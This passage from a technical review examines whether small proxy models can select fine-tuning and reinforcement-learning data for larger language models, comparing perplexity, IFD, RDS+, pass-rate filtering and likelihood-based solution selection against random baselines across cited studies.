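That last step is a guess. Kolossov and colleagues proved that treating the surrogate's predictions as correct can be a mistake, and they describe the driving result as consistent with this, but they didn't show that this mistake caused the result. The effect also appeared only where data were scarce, so it isn't a reason to prefer weak selectors in general.

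### How far this carries over to language models

The weak and strong surrogates in these experiments have the same form, inputs and task as the final model, and differ from each other only in that the weak one has seen fewer examples. A small language model may also lack the capacity to represent what its target can learn, which this theory doesn't cover. Logistic regression also has a single best solution, which training reaches, whereas fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model and usually stops after a few passes. The 40% figure therefore can't be used to estimate how much instruction data a developer can drop. The finding that a more accurate model isn't always a better selector probably does carry over, since it appeared even in this simple setting.

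In later theory, the best choice also depends on the data. Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, also analyse linear classifiers, but allow for wrong training labels. They find that when data are plentiful and the selector is excellent, it is best to keep the hardest examples if the labels are good and the easiest if they are poor. In their simulations, keeping a small set of hard examples beat using all the data only when data were plentiful and labels were good. *Hard Way, The Only Way* (2026) gives a proof that the best keep-or-drop rule favours hard examples when there are many examples per dimension and easy ones when there are few.

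Dohmatob and colleagues use their theory to explain apparently conflicting results from training Qwen2.5-32B on worked solutions to mathematics problems. On AIME 2024, a competition test, training on 1,000 carefully chosen examples gave a score of 56.7%, compared with 53.3% for the full pool of 59,000 they came from. But on the hardest AIME questions, scores mostly rose with more data, from 28.4% with 1,000 examples to 64.9% with a million. They argue that the model is already strong on most of the questions and needs only refinement there, but is weak on the hardest ones and needs much more data for them. These figures illustrate the theory but don't really test it, because they come from several papers whose data sets differ in more than size. If the theory is right, the best training data for a target model depend on which questions the developer cares about, and no single ranking by difficulty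 can be correct for all of them.

### Comparisons with random selection

For language models, the most direct test of premise 3 is to select data using the target model's own scores and compare the result with random selection. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, using Llama 2 7B and a pool of 5.8 million examples, far larger than the pools in most selection studies. The table gives average scores over seven tests.

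| Selection method | 10,000 from 200,000 | 10,000 from 5.8 million | 326,000 from 5.8 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 | 44.5 |
| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 | 47.5 |
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 | 36.6 |
| Middling perplexity | 39.4 | 38.9 | 41.3 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 | 35.7 |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 | 50.9 |

Perplexity and IFD did worse than random selection every time, even though the target model computed them. IFD did well on one test, AlpacaEval, in which an AI judge compares answers. In the largest selection it scored 57.4 there, against 43.2 for balanced random data, but on SQuAD, a reading test, it scored only 17.0 against 87.9. Ivison and colleagues found that IFD favours ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Superfiltering's main evidence also came from an AI judge, so these results are a reason to discount that evidence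 somewhat.

RDS+, the method that did best, measures similarity to the tests rather than difficulty. It compares the model's internal representation of each example with its representations of sample test questions, and keeps the closest matches. Perplexity and IFD don't use those questions, so the lead of RDS+ isn't a fair measure of which score is better in itself.

Ivison and colleagues also had eight models use RDS+ to select data for themselves and one another from a smaller pool. Only one of the eight did best when trained on its own selection, as one would expect if models had no advantage in choosing their own data. Llama 3.1 70B scored 82.1 on its own selection and 82.7 on that of Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Llama 2 7B was the best selector on average, at 63.0, ahead of both 70B models. These are mostly small differences between single training runs. The comparison also leaves out random selection,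 so it can't show whether the small models selected well or whether most selections from the pool would have worked about as well.

Two other studies suggest that it often matters little which examples are selected from a pool. Xia and colleagues, whose IFD results appear above in the discussion of OpenHermes, found that no method consistently beat random selection by more than a point on large pools. None of their significance tests against five random selections gave a p-value below 0.05, though tests on so few results can easily miss a real advantage. Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, trained Llama 2 7B on 500 to 10,000 examples, with three runs per method and three random draws. The strongest method was LESS, which favours examples whose gradients point the same way as those of sample questions from the target task. It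 led on three of five tasks, but random subsets often matched or beat other popular methods, especially as the selections grew. In some settings, even the best methods produced models that did no better than the model without fine-tuning.

Nayak and colleagues also prove an upper bound on how much selection can gain over random choice. One term of the bound shrinks as the number of selected examples *B* grows, in proportion to *B*^(-1/*d*), where *d* is the number of dimensions in the data's representation. With the 8,192 dimensions they use for LESS, going from 500 to 10,000 examples lowers this term by less than 0.04%. The bound can explain the narrowing gap only if the data vary in far fewer dimensions, which Nayak and colleagues say is possible.

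Another of their results is relevant to premise 3. They sorted the pool by similarity to the sample questions and trained on the closest group. LESS's choices gave the lowest loss on the sample questions, but a small text-embedding model's choices gave better test results on four of the five tasks. A score can therefore predict the target's loss well without selecting the data that most improve its answers.

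### Counting the cost of selection

These comparisons give every method the same number of training examples but leave out the computation spent on choosing them. Yin and Rush found that on Llama 2 7B, LESS consistently outperforms methods that select data with less computation if only training is counted. Those methods outperform LESS when selection is counted too, unless about 20 separate tasks share the gradient computation.

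Ivison and colleagues estimate that scoring all 5.8 million examples with the target model takes as much computation as training on 1.9 million. A developer who uses RDS+ to pick 10,000 examples could have trained on nearly two million random ones instead. RDS+ became worth the computation only when it selected about 326,000 examples or more. Beyond that point, it beat random selection by about two points with less computation. A 1.5-billion-parameter selector would cut the computation for scoring by nearly four fifths, but selecting with the Qwen model of that size instead of Llama 2 7B lowered the average score by 1.1 points in their cross-model test.

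*Chasing Random* (2024) finds that for three of the four selection strategies it examines, choosing the data could cost more in hardware rental than fine-tuning on the full data set, for marginal gains. In pretraining, *DsDm* (2024) reports that existing selection methods generally matched random selection or did worse. On some kinds of task, models trained with its own method matched or beat a model trained on random data with twice the computation.

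### Controls for a convincing experiment

A proxy that matches the target's own selection proves little if random data would have matched it as well. An experiment meant to show that a small model can stand in for a large one needs at least these comparisons:

- Several random subsets of the same size, each with its own training run. Some should draw evenly from each source, since balancing alone raised the random score by 3 points in Ivison and colleagues' largest selection.
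- A larger random subset that uses up the computation the other methods spend on scoring.
- The target's own selection, ideally along with one from a second training run of the target, to show how far selections differ by chance.
- The target before fine-tuning, and the target trained on the full pool.
- A rule that needs no model, such as taking the longest responses, which did as well as GPT-2's IFD scores on Alpaca-GPT4.
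- The examples that the score ranks lowest. If they train the target as well as the top ones do, the score is irrelevant on that pool.

With these in hand, a researcher can work out what share of the target's advantage over random selection the proxy keeps:

(proxy's result - random result) / (target's result - random result)

The ratio is meaningful only if the target's selection beats random selection by more than the usual variation between runs. Superfiltering meets this condition on Alpaca. Random subsets had winning scores of about 0.96, compared with 1.13 for GPT-2's top 5% and about 1.31 for LLaMA2-7B's own selections. GPT-2 therefore kept roughly half of the advantage, and copying LLaMA2-7B's choices more closely would probably have done better. On Ivison and colleagues' pool, selecting by the same score did worse than random even when the target computed it, so a closer copy would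 not have helped.

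## Agreement on which problems are hard to solve

Perplexity and IFD both score an existing solution. In reinforcement learning, the model has to find the solution itself, so developers measure difficulty by pass rate, the fraction of the model's attempts that succeed.

A solution's perplexity and the model's success rate on the problem can disagree widely about how hard the problem is. Suppose a written solution of 200 tokens depends on one unexpected step, such as a clever substitution, and a model gives the token that starts this step a probability of 1/1,000 and every other token 0.95. The perplexity is then 1.09, barely above the 1.05 it would be without the hard step, so the solution looks very easy. But if the substitution is the only way to solve the problem, the model will find it about once in a thousand attempts. Perplexity averages over all the tokens, whereas an attempt fails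 if one essential step fails. The reverse also happens, when a model reliably solves a problem by its own method but gives the textbook's solution a high perplexity.

GPT-2's pass rates would be close to zero on most mathematics problems, so a developer can learn little about pass rates from its agreement with LLaMA2-7B on perplexity. Pass rates also take more computation than perplexity, because each one requires many complete attempts at a problem, and they are noisier. With 16 attempts, an estimate of a true pass rate of 50% has a standard error of 12.5 percentage points, so even two sets of attempts by the same model would not rank problems identically.

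### How far models agree

*LLM Complexity* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared five open models with 20 to 253 billion parameters on 200 mathematics problems and 12 algorithmic tasks. The algorithmic tasks, such as sorting a list or finding numbers that add up to a target, used lists of ten different lengths.

The table below shows agreement between models as rank correlations (rho). For the algorithmic tasks, it compares their peak accuracy, which is the best accuracy a model reaches with any amount of reasoning. For the mathematics problems, it compares a related score that also counts how much reasoning a model needs. Wu and colleagues cut off the model's reasoning at several points between 1,000 and 16,000 tokens and asked for an answer each time. The score treats a problem as harder if the model starts answering correctly later.

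| Models | Same family? | Mathematics | Algorithmic tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nemotron 49B, Nemotron 253B | Yes | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| gpt-oss 20B, gpt-oss 120B | Yes | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Nemotron 49B, Qwen 235B | No | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Nemotron 253B, Qwen 235B | No | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| gpt-oss 120B, Qwen 235B | No | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| gpt-oss 20B, Qwen 235B | No | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| Nemotron 49B, gpt-oss 120B | No | 0.42 | 0.72 |
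| Nemotron 49B, gpt-oss 20B | No | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| Nemotron 253B, gpt-oss 20B | No | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| Nemotron 253B, gpt-oss 120B | No | 0.35 | 0.77 |

On mathematics, agreement across model families averages 0.47, well below most of the correlations for perplexity and IFD. Some of the disagreement is probably due to chance, because each mathematics score comes from a single piece of reasoning. Agreement should be higher on the algorithmic problems, because their scores average over 32 problems at each list length and a list of 100 numbers is often harder than a list of 10 for any model.

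Family seems to matter more than size in these data. Replacing gpt-oss 20B with gpt-oss 120B, which is six times larger, changes the mathematics correlation with each Nemotron model by about 0.01 and with Qwen by 0.08. Replacing gpt-oss 120B with Qwen raises the correlation with Nemotron 253B from 0.35 to 0.62. But a shared developer isn't essential, since Nemotron and Qwen agree with each other almost as well as the models within each family do. The smallest model here has 20 billion parameters, so these results can't show how well a 1-billion-parameter proxy would agree with a large target.

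Tuck and Verma (2025) included smaller models among the seven they tested in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*. Each model attempted 58 *New York Times* puzzles in which the solver finds as many words as possible using only seven given letters. Each puzzle was scored by F1, which combines the share of a model's words that are valid with the share of valid words it finds. Rank correlations between models' scores averaged 0.46. Qwen models agreed with one another more than with other models, but agreement between small and large Qwen models was only modest.

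Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini agreed most closely on which puzzles were hard. They come from different companies but have similar ability on these puzzles, with average F1 scores of 0.68 and 0.76. Qwen's scores ranged from 0.19 with 4 billion parameters to 0.34 with 32 billion. Similar ability may therefore help two models agree on difficulty, regardless of family. Noise may also affect agreement, because the 4B model produced only six or seven words per puzzle, and a few lucky finds could change its difficulty ranking a lot.

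Agreement can also come from a shared bias. *RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gave eight models a formal grammar (a set of rules for building strings of symbols) and asked whether a string followed it. The study compared only grammars of similar size and strings of similar length, so that models couldn't agree just because long problems are harder. Most models still agreed on which grammars and strings were hard. The exceptions were gpt-4.1-nano and gpt-4.1-mini, which agreed with each other but much less with the rest.

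Petty and colleagues attribute this to these two models answering "yes" more often as strings got longer, while most of the others leaned towards "no". The full-size gpt-4.1 also leaned towards "no", so models from the same family disagreed. Weakness doesn't explain the disagreement, since gpt-4.1-mini was more accurate than gpt-4.1, at 63% against 54%. The agreement among the other models is also somewhat suspect, because three of them scored slightly below the 50% expected from guessing, and any two models that always answered "no" would agree perfectly on which strings were hard.

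A model needs less computation to rate a problem's difficulty than to try to solve it, but such ratings can be poor predictors of how hard problems are for models to solve. The mathematics problems in Wu and colleagues' study came with difficulty ratings that GPT-4o had assigned using guidelines for human competitions. The correlations between these ratings and the five models' difficulty scores ranged from -0.11 to 0.00.

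Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained simple linear predictors of problem difficulty on the internal activations of 60 models. The best predictor's ranking of competition problems had a correlation of 0.88 with difficulty estimated from human results. For GSM8K, where the difficulty estimates came from other language models' success rates, the best correlation was 0.58. The two problem sets also differ in other ways, so the gap only suggests that a model's activations can contain good information about what is hard for people without being much use for predicting what is hard for models.

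### Why reinforcement learning needs middling pass rates

A common algorithm for reinforcement learning on checkable answers is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model samples a group of answers to one problem, and each gets a reward of 1 if correct and 0 if not. The algorithm gives each answer an advantage:

advantage = (reward - average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

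Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If every answer in the group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero, so problems that the model always or never solves are useless for training.

The amount of signal depends on the pass rate *p*. Leave out the division for a moment. A correct answer then has an advantage of 1 - *p*, and a wrong one has -*p*. Since a share *p* of the answers is correct, the average squared advantage is

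*p*(1 - *p*)² + (1 - *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 - *p*)

The variance of the rewards peaks at 0.25 when the model's pass rate is 50%, falls to about 0.05 at 5% or 95%, and is zero when the model always or never succeeds. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, which evens out the size of the advantages among groups that contain both correct and wrong answers. In groups that contain only one kind, every advantage is still zero. With eight answers per group, 99% of groups are mixed at a pass rate of 50%, but only 34% are at 5% or 95%.

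The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that many developers of reasoning models keep only problems that the starting model solves 20% to 80% of the time.

### Two models with the same ranking and different middle bands

A simple formula from item response theory, the statistics of test design, shows what happens when a small model picks the middle band for a large one. It gives a solver with ability *a* a chance of solving a problem of difficulty *b* equal to

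*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(*b* - *a*))

Say the small model has an ability of 0 and the large one an ability of 3. The large model's odds of success on any problem are then about 20 times the small one's. The table shows each model's pass rate on four problems and the chance that its 16 attempts are all correct or all wrong, in which case a developer would drop the problem.

| Difficulty *b* | Small model's pass rate | Large model's pass rate | Small model's attempts all alike | Large model's attempts all alike |
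| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| -3 | 0.95 | 0.998 | 46% | 96% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.95 | almost never | 46% |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 46% | almost never |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 96% | 46% |

The two models rank all problems identically, so their rank correlation is 1. However, the small model has a nearly 50% chance of failing all 16 attempts at the problem with difficulty 3, in which case a developer relying on the small model's results would discard the problem as unsolvable. That problem is ideal for the large model, which solves it exactly 50% of the time. The small model's ideal problem has difficulty 0, and the large model already solves it 95% of the time.

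Under the 20% to 80% rule, the small model's band runs from a difficulty of about -1.4 to 1.4 and the large model's from 1.6 to 4.4, so the two bands have no problems in common. Premise 1, that the models order the candidates alike, holds perfectly here, but premise 2, that they agree on the part to keep, fails.

A developer who knew the gap in ability could correct for it by choosing problems that the small model solves between 1.2% and 17% of the time. But measuring such low rates takes many attempts. At the hard end of this range, the small model would need about 186 attempts for a 90% chance of solving the problem at least once. The formula also assumes that all problems lie on one scale of difficulty, but the mathematics correlations above contradict this, so real models would differ in how they rank problems as well as in their bands.

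*POLARIS*, by An, Xie and colleagues, reports this mismatch on DeepScaleR, a public set of 40,000 mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning on these problems improved a 1.5-billion-parameter model a lot, but a 7-billion-parameter model gained little. The larger model's average reward soon passed 0.7, a sign that much of the set was too easy for it. Versions of the two models from the same family then attempted each problem eight times. Both solved most problems either every time or never, but the largest group for the 7B model was problems it always solved, while the largest for the 1.5B model was problems it never solved.

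They tested the explanation by training the 7B model on three versions of the set. Dropping the problems that the model had solved in all eight attempts left 26,000, and training on these worked better than training on all 40,000. Keeping only the problems that it had solved at most four times left 19,000, and training on these limited its improvement. A developer who knows that the larger model needs harder problems can therefore still remove too many of the easier ones.

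### Filtering with the trained model's own attempts

The safest remedy is to have the target model attempt the problems itself. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) sampled 16 answers per problem from each model they were about to train and kept the problems with 1 to 15 correct answers. For mathematics, they started from Skywork-OR1, a published collection of reinforcement learning problems. They then drew problems evenly from the 15 levels of difficulty, one for each possible number of correct answers.

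An and colleagues also used the target model's own attempts, eight per problem, but they removed only the problems it always solved and kept those it never solved. A problem with a true pass rate of 5% fails all eight attempts about two thirds of the time, so the model may already be able to solve many of the problems it failed, and it may become able to solve others as it improves. Keeping these problems means that many groups of answers contain no correct answer early in training. To reduce this waste, they stored correct answers from earlier passes and substituted one when all eight new attempts failed.

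Once a model has a suitable pool of problems, exactly which ones it trains on may not matter much. Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on just eight problems from its filtered pool. By the time the training reward levelled off, its score on MATH-500, a standard mathematics test, had risen by 29.7 points. At the same step, a run with 2,048 problems averaged about a point lower across the mathematics tests. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had less mathematics in its earlier training, needed at least 512 problems to generalise well. Each model's problems had passed its own filter, so these results don't show that a model could learn as well from problems filtered for a different one.

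### Filtering with another model's attempts

Attempts take a lot of computation, so some developers reuse pass rates from other models. *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* describes a first filter for coding problems that uses pass rates published with the data and keeps problems with between 1 and 10 correct answers out of 16. For mathematics, the recipe uses published pass rates from a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters. A second filter then uses the target model's own attempts. Its limit is stricter for instruction-following tasks, where it keeps only those that the target solves at most 40% of the time.

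A second filter can remove unsuitable problems that the first one kept, but it can't restore good problems that the first one discarded. When the reference model is stronger than the target, the main risk comes from the upper limit on how many correct answers a problem can have and still be kept. Suppose a model with ability 3 filters data for one with ability 0, and the limit is 10 correct answers out of 16. On a problem of difficulty 0, the stronger model has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of staying within that limit. The filter would almost always discard the problem, even though the weaker target solves it half the time and would learn the most from it.

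When the reference model is weaker than the target, a lower limit on its solve rate is riskier than an upper limit, because a problem it never solves might be one the target solves half the time. Dropping problems the weaker model always solves loses little, since a stronger target will usually solve them too. A developer who uses a small model to filter problems for a large one should therefore drop the problems the small model always solves and keep the ones it never solves for the large model to try. This still loses some useful problems if the models come from different families, since the large model will sometimes struggle with problems the small one solves.

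To train Qwen3-4B, An and colleagues started from the 53,000 problems left after removing those that the 7B model had always solved. They then filtered again for Qwen3-4B, which left 30,000. More than 40% of the problems that had been hard enough for the 7B model were unsuitable for Qwen3-4B, which has little more than half as many parameters. The smaller model was apparently the stronger one on these problems, so parameter counts would have been a misleading guide to how the range of suitable difficulty should shift.

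A proxy may also be too weak to distinguish harder problems from easier ones. Rahman and colleagues wanted to train models on graph tasks, a kind of algorithmic puzzle that is rare in pretraining data. Their smaller models, with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, solved none of the tasks in 16 attempts, so they could train only models with 7 or 8 billion. A developer who had used one of the smaller models to filter out problems it never solved would have discarded the whole set.

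When a dataset's publishers release a broad set of problems, users can filter it for their own models instead of relying on another model's results to judge difficulty. *Big-Math* (2025) offers more than 250,000 problems with checkable answers, covering a wide range of difficulty so that the set can serve models of different abilities.

### Predicting the target's pass rates during training

Even the target model's own pass rates go out of date, since training raises them. In An and colleagues' runs, most problems were hard for the models at the start of training and easy by the end. At the end of each training stage, the researchers removed problems that the model now solved more than 90% of the time.

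Dynamic sampling reselects problems at every step. The target model attempts more problems than it needs for the next update, and the algorithm discards those whose answers are all correct or all wrong. This measures difficulty exactly, but it uses a lot of computation on discarded attempts.

Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training*, replace most of these attempts with predictions from a small model. Their method, GPS, repeats four steps:

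1. The predictor estimates the target's current pass rate on every problem in the pool, from the problem's text and a summary of the training run so far.
2. The algorithm picks a batch with predicted pass rates near 50%, while also favouring problems that differ from one another and from the previous batch.
3. The target attempts these problems and trains on the results.
4. The predictor trains on the same results.

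Earlier predictors often kept a separate record for each problem, so they had little information about problems that the target model had rarely tried. GPS applies what it learns from some problems to others, so it can estimate the difficulty of a problem that the target has never tried. Its predictions became informative within a few training steps, before the target had gone through the pool once.

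The table compares GPS with random choice and dynamic sampling on the DeepScaleR problems. Accuracy is the average over five mathematics tests.

| Target | Selection | Accuracy | Training time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5B | Random | 54.9 | 16 hours |
| | Dynamic sampling | 56.5 | 30 hours |
| | GPS | 56.5 | 16 hours |
| 7B | Random | 65.5 | 40 hours |
| | Dynamic sampling | 67.0 | 77 hours |
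| | GPS | 67.4 | 49 hours |

GPS matched dynamic sampling's accuracy in far less time. Qu and colleagues also report that it trains models 1.4 to 2.0 times faster than random selection, measured in training steps. With the 7B target, the saving in hours is smaller because the model wrote longer answers, which made the full run take longer than with random selection. GPS improves accuracy over random selection by about two points, a useful but modest gain.

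*Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) takes a similar approach with BERT, a small text-reading model. It trains BERT on the rewards and perplexities that the target model already produces, so the target doesn't need to make extra attempts.

Unlike the proxies described so far, the small model that GPS uses as a predictor learns from the target's record of successes and failures instead of solving problems itself. The two models therefore don't need similar abilities. But the predictor needs that record, so it can't be used to choose data before the target starts training. Qu and colleagues also found that its predictions became less accurate on tasks very different from the training problems, and suggest that covering more fields may require training the predictor on several at once.

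## Which reasoning examples models of different sizes can learn from

A pass rate shows whether a model can already solve a problem. In supervised fine-tuning, a model can also learn from problems it never solves by itself, because each comes with a worked solution. But it learns little from a solution close to what it would have written anyway, and it may only learn to copy the wording of a solution far beyond its ability.

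A model can therefore learn from an example even if it finds the example hard to predict. Suppose a small model and a large one both find solution A to some problem easier to predict than solution B. The small model may improve only if it trains on A. The large model already writes solutions like A, so it may improve more by training on B. The better training solution would then differ between the models, even though both rank A and B the same way by difficulty.

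### Likely and unlikely solutions

To train a target model (the student) to reason, developers usually fine-tune it on solutions written by stronger models (the teachers). When a problem has several solutions, GRAPE selects the one to which the student assigns the highest probability. This assumes that a student learns more easily from solutions that resemble its own writing. Methods that favour hard examples, such as selection by IFD, assume the opposite.

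Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning*, compared GRAPE's rule with its reverse. Two teachers, Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma-3-27B, solved the competition mathematics problems in MATH12K. Each student, with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, then scored the solutions by likelihood. The researchers built two training sets for each student, one with the most likely solution to every problem and one with the least likely. They trained a copy of the student on each set for five epochs (passes through the data) and ran ten tests on it, nearly all in mathematics, four times per epoch.

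The table shows the number of tests on which each set gave the better score, excluding ties. The last two columns show the student's best scores over all five epochs, averaged across the ten tests.

| Student | Wins after one epoch, likely–unlikely | Wins after five epochs, likely–unlikely | Average best score, likely | Average best score, unlikely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5B | 10–0 | 9–0 | 23.4 | 15.6 |
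| 3B | 10–0 | 10–0 | 32.1 | 25.5 |
| 4B | 10–0 | 6–3 | 47.8 | 45.3 |
| 7B | 8–0 | 3–6 | 47.5 | 48.5 |
| 8B | 9–1 | 1–9 | 69.6 | 71.1 |

After one epoch, training on likely solutions worked better in almost every case. After five, it still worked better for the two smallest students, but unlikely solutions were better on six tests for the 7B student and on nine for the 8B student. The better choice therefore seems to depend on the length of training as well as on the student. With likely solutions, the 8B student had nearly reached its best average after a quarter of an epoch. With unlikely ones, it started about eight points lower and kept improving until the fourth epoch.

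The small students still failed after more training. Dang and colleagues show how three students trained on unlikely solutions answered a question about tan(2023*x*). The 1.5B student copied the question and then repeated "2023". The 3B student wrote a relevant identity and got stuck repeating it, while the 7B student completed the solution.

Training on unlikely solutions made the 3B student's own answers more probable under the Gemma teacher, even though the student scored worse than the copy trained on likely solutions. A student can evidently pick up a teacher's way of writing without getting more answers right. Neither set of solutions made the 1.5B student's answers more probable under Gemma.

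### A theory of what a student can learn

Dang and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which teacher and student are both linear classifiers, each defined by a list of weights. The student starts with weights *w*_0, the teacher has weights *w*_T, and the teacher labels the training examples. They prove that a student with enough capacity ends up at

*w*_end = *w*_0 + P(*w*_T - *w*_0)

The term in brackets is the gap between teacher and student. P is a projection that keeps only the part of the gap in directions the training examples cover. For a student with limited capacity, the formula is the same, except that P keeps only directions that the examples cover and the student can represent.

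In a hypothetical case, a teacher has two weights, (3, 4), and a large and a small student both start at (0, 0). The likely examples involve only the first weight, and the unlikely ones involve only the second. The large student can change both weights, but the small student can change only the first.

| Student | Trained on likely examples | Trained on unlikely examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large | (3, 0), at distance 4 from the teacher | (0, 4), at distance 3 |
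| Small | (3, 0), at distance 4 | (0, 0), at distance 5 |

The unlikely examples contain more of the teacher's knowledge, so training on them brings the large student closer to the teacher. The small student learns nothing from them and does better when trained on the likely examples.

The formula for the small student works here because each example involves only one weight, but it fails for examples that involve both. Suppose an example's label is the sum of the teacher's weights, 3 + 4 = 7. The small student can match that label only by setting its first weight to 7, but the formula predicts 3. The proof drops the part of each example that the student can't represent, even though the teacher's label still depends on that part. At (7, 0), the student is about 5.7 from the teacher, further away than when it started. So examples that a small student can only partly represent may harm it,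 which the formula rules out.

The theory also covers only the end of training. It can't explain why likely solutions work better for large students in the first epoch.

### How far size explains the reversal

The evidence for a reversal at 7B is weak. The reported score for each test is the best of 20 checkpoints (saved versions of the model), and the best checkpoint can differ between tests. This favours whichever training run fluctuates more. Some of the tests are also small. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so the 7B student's 10-point lead on it comes from three questions. When Dang and colleagues compared averages at the same checkpoint, unlikely solutions led at only 5 of the 20 checkpoints.

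The evidence is better at 8B, where unlikely solutions had a higher average score than likely ones at every checkpoint from epoch 2.25 onwards. But their lead is probably smaller than it looks. The paper's full list of checkpoints supports a win on six of the ten tests, not nine. Dang and colleagues give the best averages as 70.7 for unlikely solutions and 66.6 for likely ones, but the ten test scores they list for unlikely solutions average only 68.8.

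The students differ in more than size. The 1.5B student is a plain pretrained model, the 3B one has had instruction training, the 7B one specialises in mathematics, and the 4B and 8B ones come from a newer generation. Some of the apparent effect of size could come from differences in ability or earlier training.

Two comparisons suggest that a student's size matters apart from its ability. The 4B and 7B students did about equally well with likely solutions, at 47.8 and 47.5, but only the 7B student did better overall with unlikely ones. Dang and colleagues also repeated the experiment with Llama models. Llama-3.2-3B did better with likely solutions on nine of ten tests. Llama-3.1-8B did better with unlikely ones on six, and its average was higher with them at 16 of 20 checkpoints. The 8B model's best average was only about 21, which is lower than the 3B Qwen student's, so greater ability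 can't be the reason it benefited from unlikely solutions. However, the benefit was less than a point.

A Qwen student probably tends to assign higher probability to the Qwen teacher's solutions than to the Gemma teacher's, so the comparison may also partly be between the two teachers. The Llama students' results are a useful check because those students belong to neither teacher's family.

The main limitation for data selection with a proxy is that every student scored the solutions itself. The reversal is in the rule for using the scores, and isn't direct evidence of whether a small model's scores are right for a large one. If a 1.5B proxy and an 8B target prefer the same solutions, a developer could still use the proxy's scores by keeping the solutions the proxy finds least likely, but it would be a mistake to keep the likely ones because they had worked for the proxy. Dang and colleagues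 didn't measure how often students of different sizes prefer the same solution, or train one student on another's choices.

### Long solutions and strong teachers

In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) found a similar reversal without using the students' own scores. They trained ten students for two epochs on solutions to the same 7,500 mathematics problems. They compared long solutions, in which the teacher reflects on its own work, with short ones, and solutions from a 72-billion-parameter teacher with those from a 3-billion-parameter one. The table shows how many points, averaged over five mathematics tests, a student gained or lost by training on the long solutions instead of the short ones, or on the larger teacher's solutions instead of the smaller one's.

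| Student | Long instead of short solutions | Large instead of small teacher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | -4.7 | -3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | -7.1 | -0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | -3.1 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.7 | +6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +4.9 | +3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +13.7 | +6.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | -3.7 | -1.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | -0.6 | +1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +3.7 | +0.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +3.8 | +4.3 |

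In both families, long solutions become the better choice somewhere between 3 and 8 billion parameters, roughly where Dang and colleagues found their reversal. A developer who tried both kinds of solution on Qwen2.5-3B would choose the short ones, and Qwen2.5-32B trained on them would then score 59.3 instead of 73.0. The teacher's size has a less regular effect, and differences of half a point in this table mean little.

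These students are more alike than Dang and colleagues', since all of them had instruction training and most of the Qwen models come from one generation, though the researchers trained the largest students with a lighter method that adjusts only a small set of added parameters. Size is still only part of the explanation. Long solutions were much less of a disadvantage for a 1.5B model with extra mathematics training than for the ordinary 1.5B model. Models without instruction training generally showed a larger gap than those with it. Li and colleagues suspect that small students struggle mainly because they know too little of the subject. If so, a small proxy specialised in the target's subject might be a better guide to what the target can learn than a general model of the same size.

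Small students can also learn from long solutions if there are not too many of them. Qwen2.5-3B scored 40.3 after training only on long solutions and 43.4 after training only on short ones, but 45.9 with one long solution for every four short ones. Mixing solutions from the large and small teachers in the same proportion gave 45.8, compared with 39.7 and 39.4 when it trained on solutions from only one teacher. Llama-3.2-3B also gained from both mixtures, by about two points over the better single source. An example's value to a small model therefore depends partly on the rest of the training set, so examples can't be sorted simply into those the model can learn from and those it can't. Scoring each example separately misses this effect.

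### Looking for a better score than likelihood

If neither likely nor unlikely solutions are best for every student, likelihood may be a poor score. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) looked for a score that could be used the same way for every student. They had 11 teachers, all of which write long reasoning, solve the same 5,000 mathematics problems. They then fine-tuned five students on each teacher's solutions.

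Stronger teacher models did not always produce better students. DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, scored 91.1 on the four mathematics tests, and Qwen3-8B scored 82.5. But Qwen2.5-3B scored higher after training on reasoning examples from Qwen3-8B (34.2) than on examples from DeepSeek-R1 (29.6). The larger Qwen3-14B scored higher with DeepSeek-R1's examples (77.1) than with Qwen3-8B's (74.6).

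In these results, the 11 sets of solutions rank almost the same for Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B when ordered by the scores they produced (a rank correlation, rho, of about 0.95), but less similarly for Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-14B (0.69). The rankings differ mostly near the top, and all the students did worst with the same teacher, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus. The solutions that were best for the 3B student were only fifth best for the 14B student, which scored 2.8 points lower with them than with its best set.

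That is a much smaller loss than the 13.7 points in Li and colleagues' comparison. This may be because none of these teachers produced short solutions. It may also be because the small students trained for eight to ten epochs instead of two, which gave them more time to learn from long solutions.

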